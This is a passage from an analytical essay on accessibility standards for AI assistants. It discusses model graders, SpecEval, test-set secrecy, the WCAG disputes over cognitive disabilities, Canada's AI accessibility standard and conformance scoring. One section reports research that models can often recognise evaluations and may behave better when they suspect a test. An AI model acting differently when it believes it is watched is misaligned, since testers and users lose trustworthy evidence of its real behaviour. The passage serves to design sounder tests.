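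Model graders can also be too lenient about the things a community cares about. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o apply their community-written rubrics to 300 new AI-generated images and compared its verdicts with those of a member of the research team. The two agreed on 78–88% of the images, depending on the object. But the team member accepted 8% of the braille notetaker images, while GPT-4o accepted 20%. GPT-4o also accepted 17% of the Keralan racing boats, none of which met the rubric. Its agreement with the team member ranged from 98% on whether a cane was white to 46% on whether a drum's head was made of the right material. A newer model would probably do better, but the group should check the grader on each criterion separately, because high average agreement can hide a criterion that the grader cannot judge.

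### Rules that graders read differently

Graders agree more when a rule needs less interpretation. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of how well AI agents design software specifications, nine model verdicts on each narrow criterion agreed with one another 94% of the time. Two human reviewers agreed on about 90% of criteria, as did a model and a human. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests for undesirable behaviour in conversation, reports 87% agreement between its model grader and six people on whether a reply committed one specified violation.

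Broad rules do much worse. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three models judge 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 37% and OpenAI's o3 in 36%. Each pair of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. The researchers checked the disagreements and found that most came from different interpretations of the Spec, not carelessness. In one case, o3 objected that an educational answer about finance lacked an explicit disclaimer.

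These studies used different models and tasks, and the last was designed to strain the Spec, so wording may not explain the whole gap. But the graders' agreement on the Spec is close to what Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper found among people applying WCAG. A community that gets similar results should check the wording of its rule before replacing its graders.

### Testing developers by their own rules

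*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the rules their own developers publish. The researchers took 46 statements from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and 23 from the rules for Sparrow, a research chatbot from Google's DeepMind. For each statement, GPT-4.1 invented situations and wrote prompts to test it, and the researchers kept 20. They put the resulting 2,360 prompts to 16 models from six developers. Three of the 16, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also judged whether each answer followed the statement.

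The main comparison used a developer's own model as the grader. The researchers reasoned that a company's model should at least pass when the company's own model grades it against the company's rules. Anthropic's answers passed 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. The results changed little when the researchers averaged the verdicts of graders from all three companies, which matters because a developer's model might grade its own answers too leniently. Similarly, the model that OpenAI used to rank answers by its Spec may have matched the public's preferences for reasons other than the Spec.

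Faults in the rules caused some of the failures. OpenAI's statement on preventing imminent harm called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the graders failed models that explained how to perform CPR, even though this could save the person's life. By contrast, the rule that refusals should be short and never preachy was easy to judge, and GPT models followed it better than other models did.

The researchers chose prompts that had drawn a range of good and bad answers, so the percentages are not failure rates in everyday use. They also checked only a small sample of the prompts by hand, and the models are long out of date. Testing 20 prompts per statement can reveal a serious problem but cannot show that a model is reliable, because a model with a failure rate of nearly 14% could still get a perfect score on 20 independent prompts.

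The method would suit a community because it needs only a published rule and access to the models. The community should replace the invented prompts with its own incidents wherever it can. The invented prompts cover only the situations GPT-4.1 generated, which might not include a thumb covering a medicine label.

### Who builds and holds the photographs

If the developer builds the test set, it can unintentionally choose easy photographs, for example by asking sighted staff to take them. Blind people's own photographs contain the glare, thumbs and missing corners that the test needs to include. They may also contain names, addresses and diagnoses, which somebody has to remove before anyone else sees the pictures. The community can collect the photographs and ask a university or a standards body to keep them, which also addresses the suspicion that the community chose unfair ones.

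Publishing the photographs lets everyone check them. Because Ahmed and colleagues released their prompts, answers and verdicts, a developer that objects to a low score can find the CPR problem. With a secret test, it would have to trust the testers. But a developer can also train a model on the published photographs until it passes on those, even though it still guesses on others.

A model can learn the photographs in a test set without learning the behaviour being tested, because the set is only a sample of the millions of photographs that people will take. Web standards hardly have this problem, because a designer who picks colours to pass the contrast test has done all that the criterion requires.

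A reasonable compromise is to publish the rule, the grading instructions and some practice photographs, and keep the other photographs hidden until after the test. Zhong and colleagues similarly built their checker on one set of cases, a third of them W3C's public ones, and evaluated it on others. A model that does far better on the published photographs than on new ones of the same kind was probably trained on the published ones.

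Anyone who tests an assistant that runs on a company's servers has to send the hidden set of photographs there, so the company could have the whole set after the first test. Unless the company promises not to keep them, each new round of testing needs new photographs. A community of regular users has an advantage over a laboratory because its members regularly take new photographs.

Whoever holds the set should also limit and record attempts. A model exactly at the 1% limit has a one-in-twenty chance of passing by luck on each attempt, so a developer that could try 14 fresh sets and publish its best result would have about an even chance of passing. *evalci* (2026), a free tool for comparing models, guards against a similar problem by adjusting for every comparison a tester makes, including unreported ones.

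### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave better when it detects a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Newer models can probably tell the difference more often. A tester therefore cannot rule out that a model would be more honest about a blurred label if it suspected a test, although these results do not prove that it would.

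Sending 299 photographs of medicine boxes in one afternoon, each with a thumb over the strength, doesn't resemble ordinary use. Members can make the test more realistic by sending the photographs from their own accounts over several weeks, with messages in their own words, among their usual questions. They can also send a second batch of similar photographs with a sentence saying that this is a safety test. If the model fails less often on that batch, the group should report the result from the ordinary conversations and publish the difference.

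### What outsiders can test

A community with access only to the public app can do most of this. It can collect photographs, record the replies, grade them, compare competing assistants and repeat the test after an update. Seven failures in 299 independent photographs would be good evidence that the app broke the 1% limit on the dates of the test, whether or not the developer permitted the test.

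Showing that an app complies is harder, because the community can't be sure which version of the model it tested. The company may change the model during the test or give different users different versions. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier audits that found providers may serve compressed versions of their models without disclosing it. Only the developer can confirm which version answered, keep it unchanged during the test, and say whether the photographs were in its training data. The developer also controls access to the model before release, when failures are easiest to fix.

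Another missing number is how often people photograph labels that nobody could read, which the developer's usage records would show. A 1% failure rate means one failure a day if this happens a hundred times a day, but 10,000 if it happens a million times. Unless a law requires an audit, the community has to ask the developer for all of this information, and it should ask before the test, while the developer still expects to pass.

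## Needs that a pass-or-fail test leaves out

The medicine-label test works because people can mostly agree on whether a label is readable. Other needs have no clear line between pass and fail. Someone with a learning disability might want an AI assistant to explain a letter about their benefits clearly enough that they know what to do, and they could lose the money if they misunderstand it. But an explanation that is clear to one person can confuse another, and a tester who has never struggled with an official letter is a poor judge of what will be clear to someone who has.

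W3C has argued since the early 2000s about the same problem on websites, where pass-or-fail tests leave out some users' needs. This matters most to people with cognitive or learning disabilities, which can affect memory, attention, reading or understanding.

### The objection to WCAG 2.0

In April 2006 W3C published a draft of WCAG 2.0 for what it hoped would be final comments. The draft claimed to serve people with learning difficulties and cognitive limitations, among others. On 20 June Lisa Seeman, an invited expert in the working group, filed a formal objection to that claim. Seeman (2006) and the co-signers argued that the criteria for making content understandable largely left out these people's needs. Other groups had published better guidance, but designers who thought WCAG already covered those needs would not look for it.

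The objectors asked W3C to take these disabilities off its list, say that the guidelines might provide some benefit, and state that it intended to write more criteria, but they didn't demand any particular rule.

Seeman (2016) later put the number of signatories at almost 60 organisations and individuals. The names run together in the original message, but W3C's reply lists them on separate lines, with 58 entries: 53 people, including Seeman, and five organisations. Some of the people worked for those organisations. The signatories included staff of Inclusion Europe and the British charity Mencap, as well as Gian Sampson-Wild, the critic of testability.

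As Seeman understood the rules, only working group members could formally object, so everyone else's signature counted as an ordinary comment. In a covering email, Seeman (2006) doubted that more than a handful of members believed the draft met all the needs of these users. Seeman also proposed studying the different disabilities, finding out what difficulties each group has online, comparing those difficulties with existing techniques, inventing new ones, and testing them with users.

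The British Standards Institution made the same complaint, partly in identical words, in a comment logged by W3C. Others objected to how the draft assigned its levels, then numbered 1 to 3 and roughly equivalent to today's A, AA and AAA. Juicy Studio's *Formal Objection WCAG Claiming Address Cognitive Limitations* pointed out that level 1 required a page's code to identify its language, while the criteria on jargon, idioms and reading ability were all at level 3. A page could therefore meet the minimum even if its text was very hard to understand.

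In a comment included in W3C's *WCAG 2.0 Comments on Cognitive, Learning, and Language Disabilities* (2007), the Danish Council of Organisations of Disabled People said that the EU and many national governments aimed only for level 2. They would therefore ignore a rule at level 3, even though WCAG 1.0 had given clear language its highest priority.

### What W3C changed

Gregg Vanderheiden, who co-chaired the working group, invited the objectors to two conference calls in December 2006. In his *Letter of invitation re cognitive language and learning aspects of WCAG 2.0* (2006), he agreed that the draft did not meet every cognitive need but refused to remove the claim altogether. He wrote that the draft already helped, for example by requiring consistent design and relaxing time limits. He added that governments would probably use WCAG as an international standard, so its requirements had to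 apply to all web content, be achievable on every site and be verifiable.

The accessibility writer Joe Clark published an angry account of the calls by an unnamed participant, who thought the first call was meant to persuade the objectors that nobody could define cognitive disability and that there was too little research on how to help. The account is one person's view, but it shows how the demand for evidence looked to someone on the objectors' side.

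The formal reply came in May 2007, eleven months after the objection. Guarino Reid (2007), in *Your comments on WCAG 2.0 Last Call Draft of April 2006*, reported that the introduction now said WCAG addressed only some of the needs of people with cognitive, learning and language disabilities. The group had also added optional advice and three new criteria:

- Sections of content have headings.
- Forms have labels or instructions.
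- Users who submit information can reverse the transaction, have their entries checked for errors, or review them before finalising.

The objectors got the warning they had asked for, and a little more. But it helps only people who read the introduction, and a company that wants to pass an audit will go straight to the criteria.

### Plain language and WCAG 2.1

After WCAG 2.0 came out, Seeman and others formed a W3C task force on cognitive and learning disabilities, as Seeman describes in the Institute on Community Integration's *Adding Plain Language Standards to the WCAG*. By late 2016 the task force was preparing proposals for version 2.1. One working-group member recalled a promise that the next version would cover cognitive needs, and asked for proof. Seeman found Vanderheiden's letter, which said only that W3C expected to include new research "eventually". Kirkpatrick (2016), by then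 a co-chair, agreed that WCAG 2.0 fell short and said the task force's work matched Seeman's 2006 plan.

The most instructive proposal was about plain language. By February 2017 Seeman had narrowed it to navigation, labels, instructions, and error messages that need a response. In an exchange forwarded by Gower (2017), Seeman suggested that this text use either the 1,500 most common words or the most common term for a concept "in the current context". The second option would let a physics site use the word "neutrino".

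Vanderheiden called this clever but untestable, because nobody had defined the context. If the context was the author's own website, every word on the site would pass. If it was science websites, somebody would have to decide which sites qualified and count their words. The 1,500-word list contained most prepositions but few nouns, and W3C could not have written WCAG itself with it.

The task force answered the first point by tying the context to a public list of word frequencies. Foliot quoted that draft while raising further objections. In May, Vanderheiden (2017) wrote that the 1,500-word list was testable, but that most websites could not use it without losing functionality. Another member, Jason White, explained a concern about free speech, that a restricted vocabulary might prevent an author from expressing an idea at all. Seeman replied that the list was only one way to comply, and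 asked the group exactly which of its conditions for new criteria the proposal failed.

The group never reached consensus. W3C's *Draft Responses to Dec WD Issues 211* lists the outcomes of ten cognitive proposals that a commenter had asked the group to keep. The group deferred eight, including plain language, which the task force had proposed for level A. It kept a proposal on timeouts at AAA and turned one on personalisation into two criteria, at AA and AAA. According to the draft, "Deferral is not rejection," but version 2.2 still has no plain-language criterion at A or AA.

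### Does testability exclude people?

Sampson-Wild argues that W3C's web accessibility standards leave out any need that testers cannot verify. In A List Apart, she recalls that in April 2004 she cast the only vote against making every criterion testable.

W3C's 2020 draft on conformance problems makes much the same point. It calls testability a "structural barrier" for people whose needs are not strictly testable, in a passage that Campbell (2020) and members of the task force discussed by email. The task force had proposed 70 criteria for WCAG 2.1. Four to six were included, depending on how one counts, and only one of them was at level AA.

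But testability only partly explains why these needs were left out. The 1,500-word list failed even though its leading critic thought it was testable. In the same email discussion, Seeman said that many proposals had been more testable than existing criteria. Opponents, Seeman said, had also complained about the burden on authors, the lack of software tools and whether a rule suited every kind of website. Seeman's favourite example was Microsoft's objection that one proposal would not suit "self programming routers". Campbell denied that this objection alone had defeated the proposal, but agreed that organisations could object on such grounds. The 2007 comments show an earlier example, in which W3C kept a criterion on context-sensitive help at level 3 because it did not suit every website, rather than because it was untestable.

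W3C also applied its rule unevenly. It accepted criteria that helped blind users on the prediction that testers would agree, but for some proposals to help people with cognitive disabilities, it required every doubt to be resolved first. Sampson-Wild asked why a standard that used the word "predictable" could not use "clear" or "simple". Brajnik and colleagues found that only five of 61 criteria reached 80% agreement, which makes the question harder to dismiss.

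When a developer rejects a requirement as untestable, the community should ask whether the developer would accept it if somebody produced a test. If not, the real objection is cost or scope, and the community can argue about that instead of spending a year on better wording.

Defenders of testability have a strong point that if a law simply required clear letters, one inspector might fail a letter that another would pass, and the company couldn't know in advance which inspector it would get. Companies with good lawyers would win most of these disputes. As WebAIM acknowledged, measurable criteria are also easier to adopt in law, where they may do the most good. These are good reasons not to punish a company for breaking a vague rule, but a law can still require the company to take checkable steps to address a need that nobody can measure well.

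### How much WCAG covers

Blind people have more criteria written for them than most groups, but these also leave a lot out. *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story* (Power, Freire and colleagues, 2012) reports on 32 blind people who carried out typical tasks, such as booking concert tickets, on 16 websites. Ten people tried each site with a screen reader, saying aloud what they were thinking and rating the severity of each problem. The researchers then checked whether any WCAG criterion clearly addressed each problem.

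The participants encountered 1,383 problems, counting repeats, and WCAG 2.0 covered 50.4% of them. The largest gaps involved finding information. No criterion covered the 99 cases in which information was on an unexpected page, or the 88 in which it was missing from the page where the participant expected it.

Meeting a criterion did not always help. In 8.4% of all the problems, the page passed the relevant criterion. For example, there were 117 cases in which people could not tell where a link led, and in 41 of them the site had followed the criterion on links. Full compliance by every site could have directly removed at most 42% of the problems (50.4% − 8.4%).

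These percentages depend on the sites tested. Most of the sites broke many criteria, so people could run into many problems that WCAG covers. On a fully compliant site, the covered share would be lower, even though the site would be better. The researchers also found no significant difference in the number of problems between the five sites that met level A and the nine that met no level, but these samples are small. Across 15 of the sites, those that broke more criteria did tend to cause more problems.

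Power and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people rated problems that affect all users as more severe than sighted people did. They use this finding to answer people who would call a badly organised website a general usability problem and leave it out of an accessibility standard. The finding seems right, since a sighted person can glance over a page and leave, while a screen-reader user may have to listen to much of it.

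Power and colleagues summarise older studies of WCAG 1.0, whose results varied. In one study, with seven users and two websites, WCAG 1.0 covered 27% of problems. In a much larger British study, with 100 websites and people with many kinds of disability, it covered 55%. Freire (2012), in *Disabled people and the Web*, extended the York research to other people who have difficulty reading print. WCAG has 25 more criteria now than in 2012, so its coverage may well be higher.

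A community could run the same kind of study on an AI assistant. Members would use the assistant for everyday tasks, record every problem, and count how many their draft requirements covered. They could then write requirements for the problems the draft missed.

### Canada's process standard

Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025) is a national standard for organisations that build, buy or use AI. It concentrates on processes and intended outcomes, and leaves precise guidance for later. It acknowledges that precise, testable specifications best support compliance, but argues that disabled people's needs vary too much, and AI changes too fast, for precision to work.

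The agency's rules reserve at least 30% of the places on a technical committee for people with disabilities and lived experience, and another 30% for groups such as Indigenous peoples, women and visible minorities. The agency pays disabled members to take part and provides for their access needs. The standard lists 17 committee members, so under the 30% rule at least six should have had a disability. The list does not show which members did, and Accessibility Standards Canada's *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI* says only that disabled people and members of "equity-deserving groups" together made up most of the committee.

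The members' affiliations are more informative than the standard's own categories, which place two disability advocates under government and a Statistics Canada adviser under business. Six members came from universities or colleges, four from companies, three from Canadian public bodies, three from disability organisations and one from an AI-ethics group. Both members from federations of disability organisations were European, and no member came from a company that makes a leading chatbot.

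The Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto wrote the original draft, and its director, Jutta Treviranus, chaired the committee. A student project by Neogi (2024) aimed to give non-technical committee members the legal and technical background they needed to make informed decisions. Other standards bodies would do well to offer similar background, because reserved seats help people less when they cannot follow the discussion.

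The standard uses "shall" for everything an organisation must do to comply. For example, organisations must keep a public register of harms, buy a system only after neutral experts have checked it, and stop using a system that no longer meets the accessibility or equity criteria. They may not delay protecting disabled people from serious harm just because nobody can quantify the risk. But compliance is voluntary. The agency cannot enforce the standard, though it can recommend it to the responsible minister. Baker Botts' *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence* predicts that buyers will start to demand parts of the standard anyway.

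### What an auditor could check

Clause 12.5.2 requires an organisation to have relevant disabled people, or their organisations, test a system's accessibility before using it, and to pay them fairly. An auditor can ask for contracts, payments, dated test reports and the testers' names, and can phone the testers. If the system went live in March and was first tested in June, the organisation broke the clause.

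The auditor would have more trouble judging "relevant" and "fairly". Three blind testers may not be enough for a system that people with learning disabilities will also use, but the clause sets no minimum. It also doesn't require the organisation to fix what the testers find. Other clauses require an accessible system, but they rely largely on a European standard that incorporates WCAG's criteria, so they have the same gaps as WCAG.

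Clause 11.1.2 requires organisations to "validate and tune" their systems to perform comparably for disabled people and others in accuracy, reliability and robustness. Clause 11.1.3 requires them to report results for disabled people separately, and an auditor can easily check whether those separate results exist.

Suppose a speech-recognition system gets 95% of words right for most speakers and 80% for disabled speakers. The clause doesn't specify how close the two figures must be to count as comparable, so two competent auditors could reach opposite verdicts. The 80% is also an average, and accuracy might be only 40% for people whose speech is hardest to recognise.

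The standard offers a way to address this in Clause 12.8.3, which requires thresholds for unacceptable risk and harm to be set with national disability organisations and other experts. A disability organisation could use that requirement to negotiate a limit, such as a gap of no more than five percentage points for each named group on an agreed set of recordings. The vague clause would then have a testable criterion, and the organisation could change the limit as the technology improved.

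### The Trust Meter

OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), which followed in May, gives more technical guidance to support the Canadian standard. Three of its ten named participants, including Treviranus, had also sat on that standard's committee. Despite its name, the specification does not measure anything. It is non-normative and sets no conformance requirements that anyone could breach.

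A system that learns from typical cases does worse on unusual ones, such as a job applicant whose disability has left gaps in their employment history. The Canadian standard calls this statistical discrimination. Adding more data about disabled people to the training set may not solve the problem, because disabled people also differ greatly from one another.

For systems trained to do one task, such as sorting applications, the main remedy it describes is to compare each new case with the training examples. If a case is too different, the system passes it to a person. The developer must check that this comparison works on the kind of data the system will receive in use.

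General-purpose chatbots are harder to handle because people can type anything into them, and the specification states that testing cannot provide certainty. It also states that human reviewers lose concentration when a system is usually right. To guard against this, an organisation can insert invented cases with known answers and check whether reviewers notice the errors. A regulator could easily turn that suggestion into a requirement by setting a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

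### Other ways to protect a need

The table applies five remedies to the benefits letter. All the examples and numbers are invented.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Process requirement | Before each major release, the developer pays people with learning disabilities to review how its assistant explains official letters | Missing contracts or payments, or reviews dated after the release |
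| Test with affected users | After hearing the explanation, at least 16 of 20 people with learning disabilities can say what they must do and by when | Fewer than 16 can |
| Public assertion | The developer states publicly that it ran such a test in March and fixed the faults it found | Records or testers contradict the statement |
| Measurable stand-in | The explanation begins with the action and the deadline, and no sentence exceeds 15 words | A missing deadline or a 20-word sentence |
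| Human alternative | The benefits office offers a free explanation from a trained person just as quickly | A refusal, a charge or a longer wait |

A process requirement is useful when nobody yet knows what good behaviour looks like. During the plain-language debate, a participant quoted by White wanted designers to follow a process instead of a word list, asking users to sort a site's topics into groups and then building the menu from the results. But a company can follow every step and ignore what it learns. Publishing the findings helps, as does a register like the Canadian one. A community member can submit a complaint, consent to its publication, and see whether it appears.

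Public assertions suit a developer that won't let outsiders watch its tests. W3C (2026) includes assertions, which are claims about an organisation's own procedures, alongside requirements in its draft of WCAG 3. An assertion has to name a date, a number of people and a result, because a claim like "We care about clarity" can't be proved false. An assertion that meets this standard and is true may still describe a poor test.

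Stand-ins are the easiest remedy to check and also the easiest to game. WCAG 2.0 kept one at its highest level, requiring extra help or a simpler version when text requires reading ability beyond lower secondary education. Critics in 2006 pointed out that some people read well but get lost in a complicated document. Similarly, an assistant could explain a letter in very short sentences and still get the deadline wrong. A stand-in is safest as a minimum requirement alongside another remedy.

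For the benefits letter, the best main rule is a test with affected users, because it measures what people want from the explanation. Seeman reported in 2017 that the working group would not accept user testing as a way to verify plain language. A small website could not be expected to recruit 20 people for every page, but a few companies supply the assistants that most people use, and each can afford the test. An assistant can also give one person a simpler explanation without changing anyone else's, which removes much of the worry about restricting authors.

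But twenty people are too few for a precise result. If 16 of them understand, the true share could be between about 56% and 94%. The test also needs many different letters and people with different disabilities, because pictures that help one person may distract another.

A requirement to offer a human alternative can be written without defining a clear explanation, so it can protect people whom every test has missed. The Canadian standard gives the example of a deaf person who must be able to refuse an AI sign-language interpreter and get a human one without penalty. An auditor can make the same request to the AI and to the human service and compare the waits. But the human service needs checking too, because people can also be prejudiced or careless, as the Trust Meter specification points out. A human alternative also works only where an organisation is responsible for the decision, so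 it doesn't help someone at home who asks a chatbot about a letter late at night, when nobody else is available.

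## Setting levels, defining conformance claims and revising the standard

A community with a set of criteria still has to decide which ones every developer must meet. The WCAG working group did this by assigning each criterion to level A, AA or AAA. A company that claims AA under version 2.2 must meet the 31 criteria at A and the 24 at AA. It can ignore the 31 at AAA, which are more than a third of the total.

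### How a criterion gets its level

W3C's guidance on conformance lists what the group considered when setting levels, including whether assistive technology or a workaround could still help the user if a page failed the criterion, whether every kind of website could meet it, whether authors could learn how in about a week, and whether it would restrict how a page looked or worked. A level therefore reflects both how much users need a criterion and how much of a burden it places on authors. A criterion that some people badly need can end up at AAA because that burden is high.

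Lawmakers chose AA largely because the levels above and below it were unattractive. W3C advises against requiring AAA across whole sites, since some content cannot meet all the AAA criteria. Level A sets no minimum for text contrast and doesn't require captions on live video. Governments already favoured AA before W3C finished WCAG 2.0, as the Danish Council of Organisations of Disabled People complained at the time.

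Once laws cite AA, moving a criterion up to AAA removes it from nearly every legal duty. W3C's *Accessibility Guidelines Working Group Meeting Resolutions* records such a move in March 2023, while the group was finishing version 2.2. The criterion, Focus Appearance, sets a minimum size and contrast for the marker that shows keyboard users which button or link they are on. It remains in the standard, but a law that requires 2.2 at AA doesn't require it. Lawmakers could require individual AAA criteria for particular services, though they rarely do.

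So the level can matter more than the wording. A modest criterion at AA will probably change more products than an excellent one at AAA. Before a community spends months on the text, it should ask which level the committee has in mind. If the committee objects to the cost, the community might narrow the rule to large companies, or to the most dangerous situations, until it qualifies for the compulsory level.

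It should also watch for a committee that splits a rule between levels. If the only compulsory part of the medicine-label rule were its ban on presenting guesses as fact, an assistant could comply by refusing to read any label.

### Whole pages and every criterion

Conformance to WCAG 2 applies to whole pages, so an owner can't exclude a part that fails. One meaningful image without a text alternative is enough to make the page fail. If the page is one step in a process, such as buying a ticket, every step has to conform.

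Owners of large sites can object that full conformance is unrealistic. If each page on a 1,000-page site has a 99.9% chance of conforming, independently of the others, the chance that they all conform is only about 37%, and a news site adds new pages all day. In the minutes of W3C's *AGWG Teleconference* (21 July 2026), one member of the working group called full conformance "pretty much impossible for anything very large, very dynamic", and a Google employee agreed that it wasn't feasible.

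Others in the group think the problem lies in enforcement. In W3C's *AGWG Teleconference* (7 July 2026), Gregg Vanderheiden pointed out that people rarely obey every traffic law, yet nobody writes a law requiring drivers to obey 80% of them. Instead, someone decides which breaches to pursue. Two weeks later he added that a tolerance only moves the requirement, because "five, give or take a half" means 4.5. A participant from the Netherlands said that some Dutch sites conform fully.

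Vanderheiden's argument is convincing where an enforcer uses sensible discretion, but less reassuring to a company that anyone can sue over a single missing description.

### Fifty criteria at once

AI systems run into the same arithmetic with far fewer parts. If a system has a 99% chance of passing each of 50 independent criteria, its chance of passing all of them is:

0.99^50 = 0.605, or about 60%

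Real criteria are not independent, since a model that guesses at medicine labels probably guesses at use-by dates too. The chance of passing every criterion could therefore be anywhere from 50%, if the failures never coincide, to 99%, if they always do. To have a 95% chance of passing 50 independent criteria, the system would need about a 99.9% chance on each.

Small tests make this much worse. A model that breaks the medicine-label rule in 0.1% of cases, a tenth of the permitted rate, has about a 92% chance of passing the 473-photograph test described earlier. If it had the same chance of passing each of 50 independent tests, it would pass all 50 less than 2% of the time.

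A regulator has the opposite problem, because it may find a breach where there is none. A model exactly at the 1% limit has about a 3% chance of failing on at least seven of 299 photographs, which counts as proof of a breach. If the regulator ran 50 such tests, it would have about a four in five chance of wrongly finding at least one breach. It should therefore confirm any breach on new photographs before it imposes a penalty.

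The standard does not need to let developers conform by meeting only 80% of the criteria, because each AI criterion already has a permitted failure rate. Larger tests and a short list of compulsory criteria prevent most failures caused by chance without excusing developers from any rule.

### All-or-nothing, scores and critical failures

A standard can combine its criteria in several ways, and the choice can determine which of two products passes. Suppose a standard has 50 criteria, ten of them critical. Assistant X meets 49 but fails a critical one because it makes up medicine strengths. Assistant Y meets all ten critical criteria but fails four of the others, including one on explaining abbreviations.

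| Design | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing: meet all 50 | Fails | Fails |
| Score: meet at least 95% | Passes with 98% | Fails with 92% |
| Critical failures: meet all ten critical criteria and at least 36 of the other 40 | Fails | Passes |

All-or-nothing conformance is the simplest to put into law, but it treats a product that nearly passes the same as one that fails badly. A score shows progress and lets buyers compare products, but it also lets a developer fix the easy problems and skip the dangerous one, as Assistant X did. The critical-failure design avoids this, provided people can agree on which failures are critical.

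In 2026, W3C's working group tested a score for measuring progress, and *AGWG Teleconference* (2 June 2026) gives the results. A small team checked websites page by page and calculated how many of the criteria each page failed. Even "pretty awful" sites mostly scored above 50%. A criterion that didn't apply counted as a pass, so a page without video earned credit for captions. One participant suggested leaving such criteria out of a second score.

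One large site fully met only 19 of 55 criteria on the usual pass-or-fail count, yet the disabled people who tested it, most of whom had visual disabilities, had a much better experience than that suggests. The group's co-chair thought this was because each visitor meets only a few of the faults scattered across the site's big pages. The proportion of items on each page that had a fault seemed to match users' experience better, but the team had tried this measure on only two sites.

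The team found severity hardest to judge, although its judgements were fairly consistent. A missing label stops a purchase if it is on the checkout button but may not matter on a banner. The team also worried that a site could solve every problem for one group of disabled people and none for another. Scoring AI systems would carry the same risk, so a community that accepts scoring should insist on a minimum score for each affected group.

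### Where WCAG 3 stands

Trade accounts of WCAG 3 contradict one another because W3C has changed the design several times. Accessibility Checker's *The Big Shift* still describes a graded scale from 0 to 4, although W3C removed ratings, scoring and "critical errors" from the draft in April 2022, according to its *WCAG 3 Timeline*. ADA Compliance Pros describes the Bronze, Silver and Gold conformance levels in the draft of March 2026, which W3C replaced six months later.

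The latest draft, dated 10 September 2026, has one conformance level. A product conforms if it meets every core requirement. Supplemental requirements go further and are optional, as are assertions about an organisation's own procedures. The draft also tags each core requirement by the worst harm that a failure could do, and W3C uses the tags to build six tiers for reporting:

| Tier | What the product must meet |
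|---|---|
| 1. Avoid physical harm | Core requirements that prevent immediate physical harm, or unreasonable medical, financial, legal, privacy or security risk |
| 2. Foundational access | Also those that prevent a barrier, which can stop someone from proceeding |
| 3. Conformance | Also those that prevent friction, which can hinder someone, so that the product meets every core requirement |
| 4. Bronze | Also some supplemental requirements and assertions about content |
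| 5. Silver | Also more of both |
| 6. Gold | Also some assertions about the organisation |

W3C has not yet set the numbers for the top three tiers, and the tiers have no effect on conformance. In March, "Bronze" was the lowest level of conformance, but it now goes beyond conformance.

These tags would probably split the medicine-label rule across two tiers. Inventing a medicine's strength is a medical risk and belongs in tier 1, while refusing to read a clear label looks more like a barrier, which belongs in tier 2. A law that required only tier 1 would let a system comply by refusing to read clear labels.

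Conforming at the single level still means meeting every requirement, and the list is now longer. ADA Compliance Pros counted 92 readable core requirements in the March draft. A system with a 99% chance of passing each of 92 independent requirements would pass them all about 40% of the time. The comparison with WCAG 2's 55 criteria is rough, though, because the new requirements are narrower.

Assertions are easier to make than they sound. For a usability test of captions, the draft requires an organisation to publish who is making the statement and when the test took place, but only recommends keeping internal records of how many disabled people took part. W3C (2026) acknowledged in its March explainer that independent testers cannot verify such work, and did not let assertions replace core requirements.

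The WCAG 3 draft has a guideline that algorithms must not disadvantage or harm users, but supports it only with assertions. In one, an organisation states that it trains AI models on unbiased disability-related information "proportional to the general population". A condition found in one person in 200 would then account for about half a percent of that information, which may be far too little. A company could also conform to WCAG 3 without making the assertion.

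### The disputes over the draft

In the July survey, six people wanted scoring in the binding part of WCAG 3 and thirteen did not. The September draft leaves it out, but W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* still invites comments on a scoring alternative. Andrew Kirkpatrick, a former co-chair, had argued for several levels because countries would otherwise invent their own. Products sold in many countries would then face conflicting rules, and the extra complexity would leave less room for accessibility work.

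A deaf member who uses sign language objected to ranking needs at all. The member said that people who don't understand a need tend to mark it as less important, and that the result depends on who is present. This member wants to know whether a product has interpreters and adjustable captions, and can't tell that from an AA claim. The co-chair replied that feasibility also counts, since finding enough interpreters can be expensive. The September draft makes sign language for recorded audio supplemental. For live events, it includes only an assertion about having a policy.

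Plain language has fared slightly better. Requirements to explain abbreviations and summarise long texts are now core. The proposal to use common words, which the group deferred from WCAG 2.1, has returned as a supplemental requirement. A note suggests that governments could make it compulsory for public services and education. That would help people with cognitive disabilities, but only where governments act on the suggestion.

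Lisa Seeman, who led the 2006 objection, proposed a different structure in October 2025 (Seeman, 2025). She wanted the group to agree on clear rules for sorting requirements before sorting any, and then to divide the core requirements by functional need. A government could then require the core for some groups one year and the rest the next. Governments would at least have to name the people they were leaving until later, whereas placing requirements at AAA hides who is waiting. But governments could easily extend the delay, and people with cognitive disabilities have good reason to fear being last again.

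Even the schedule for WCAG 3 is uncertain. W3C's *[PROPOSED] Accessibility Guidelines Working Group Charter* (2026) still gives late 2027 for it, while the *Introduction* gives an estimate of a few more years. When W3C's members reviewed the charter, 27 organisations supported it and six filed formal objections. W3C will keep WCAG 2 in force for several years after finishing WCAG 3, so a community that needs a rule soon should not wait for the new version.

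### What an AI conformance claim must name

W3C (2026) resolved in May to keep conformance claims optional for website owners in WCAG 3 and not to make testing a condition of conformance. That is reasonable for a web page, which anyone can inspect. But an outsider can't see which model an AI system is using, so a requirement is hard to enforce unless the developer has to make a conformance claim.

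The claim should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. The examples below are invented.

| Item | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and level | Medicine Label Rules 1.2, core level | The developer chooses the easiest version |
| Product | LabelHelp for Android 8.1, free plan | Only the paid plan uses the model that passed |
| Model version | The exact identifier, including any compressed variant | The company swaps in a cheaper model |
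| System instructions | A dated copy held by the tester | One new sentence tells the assistant always to give an answer |
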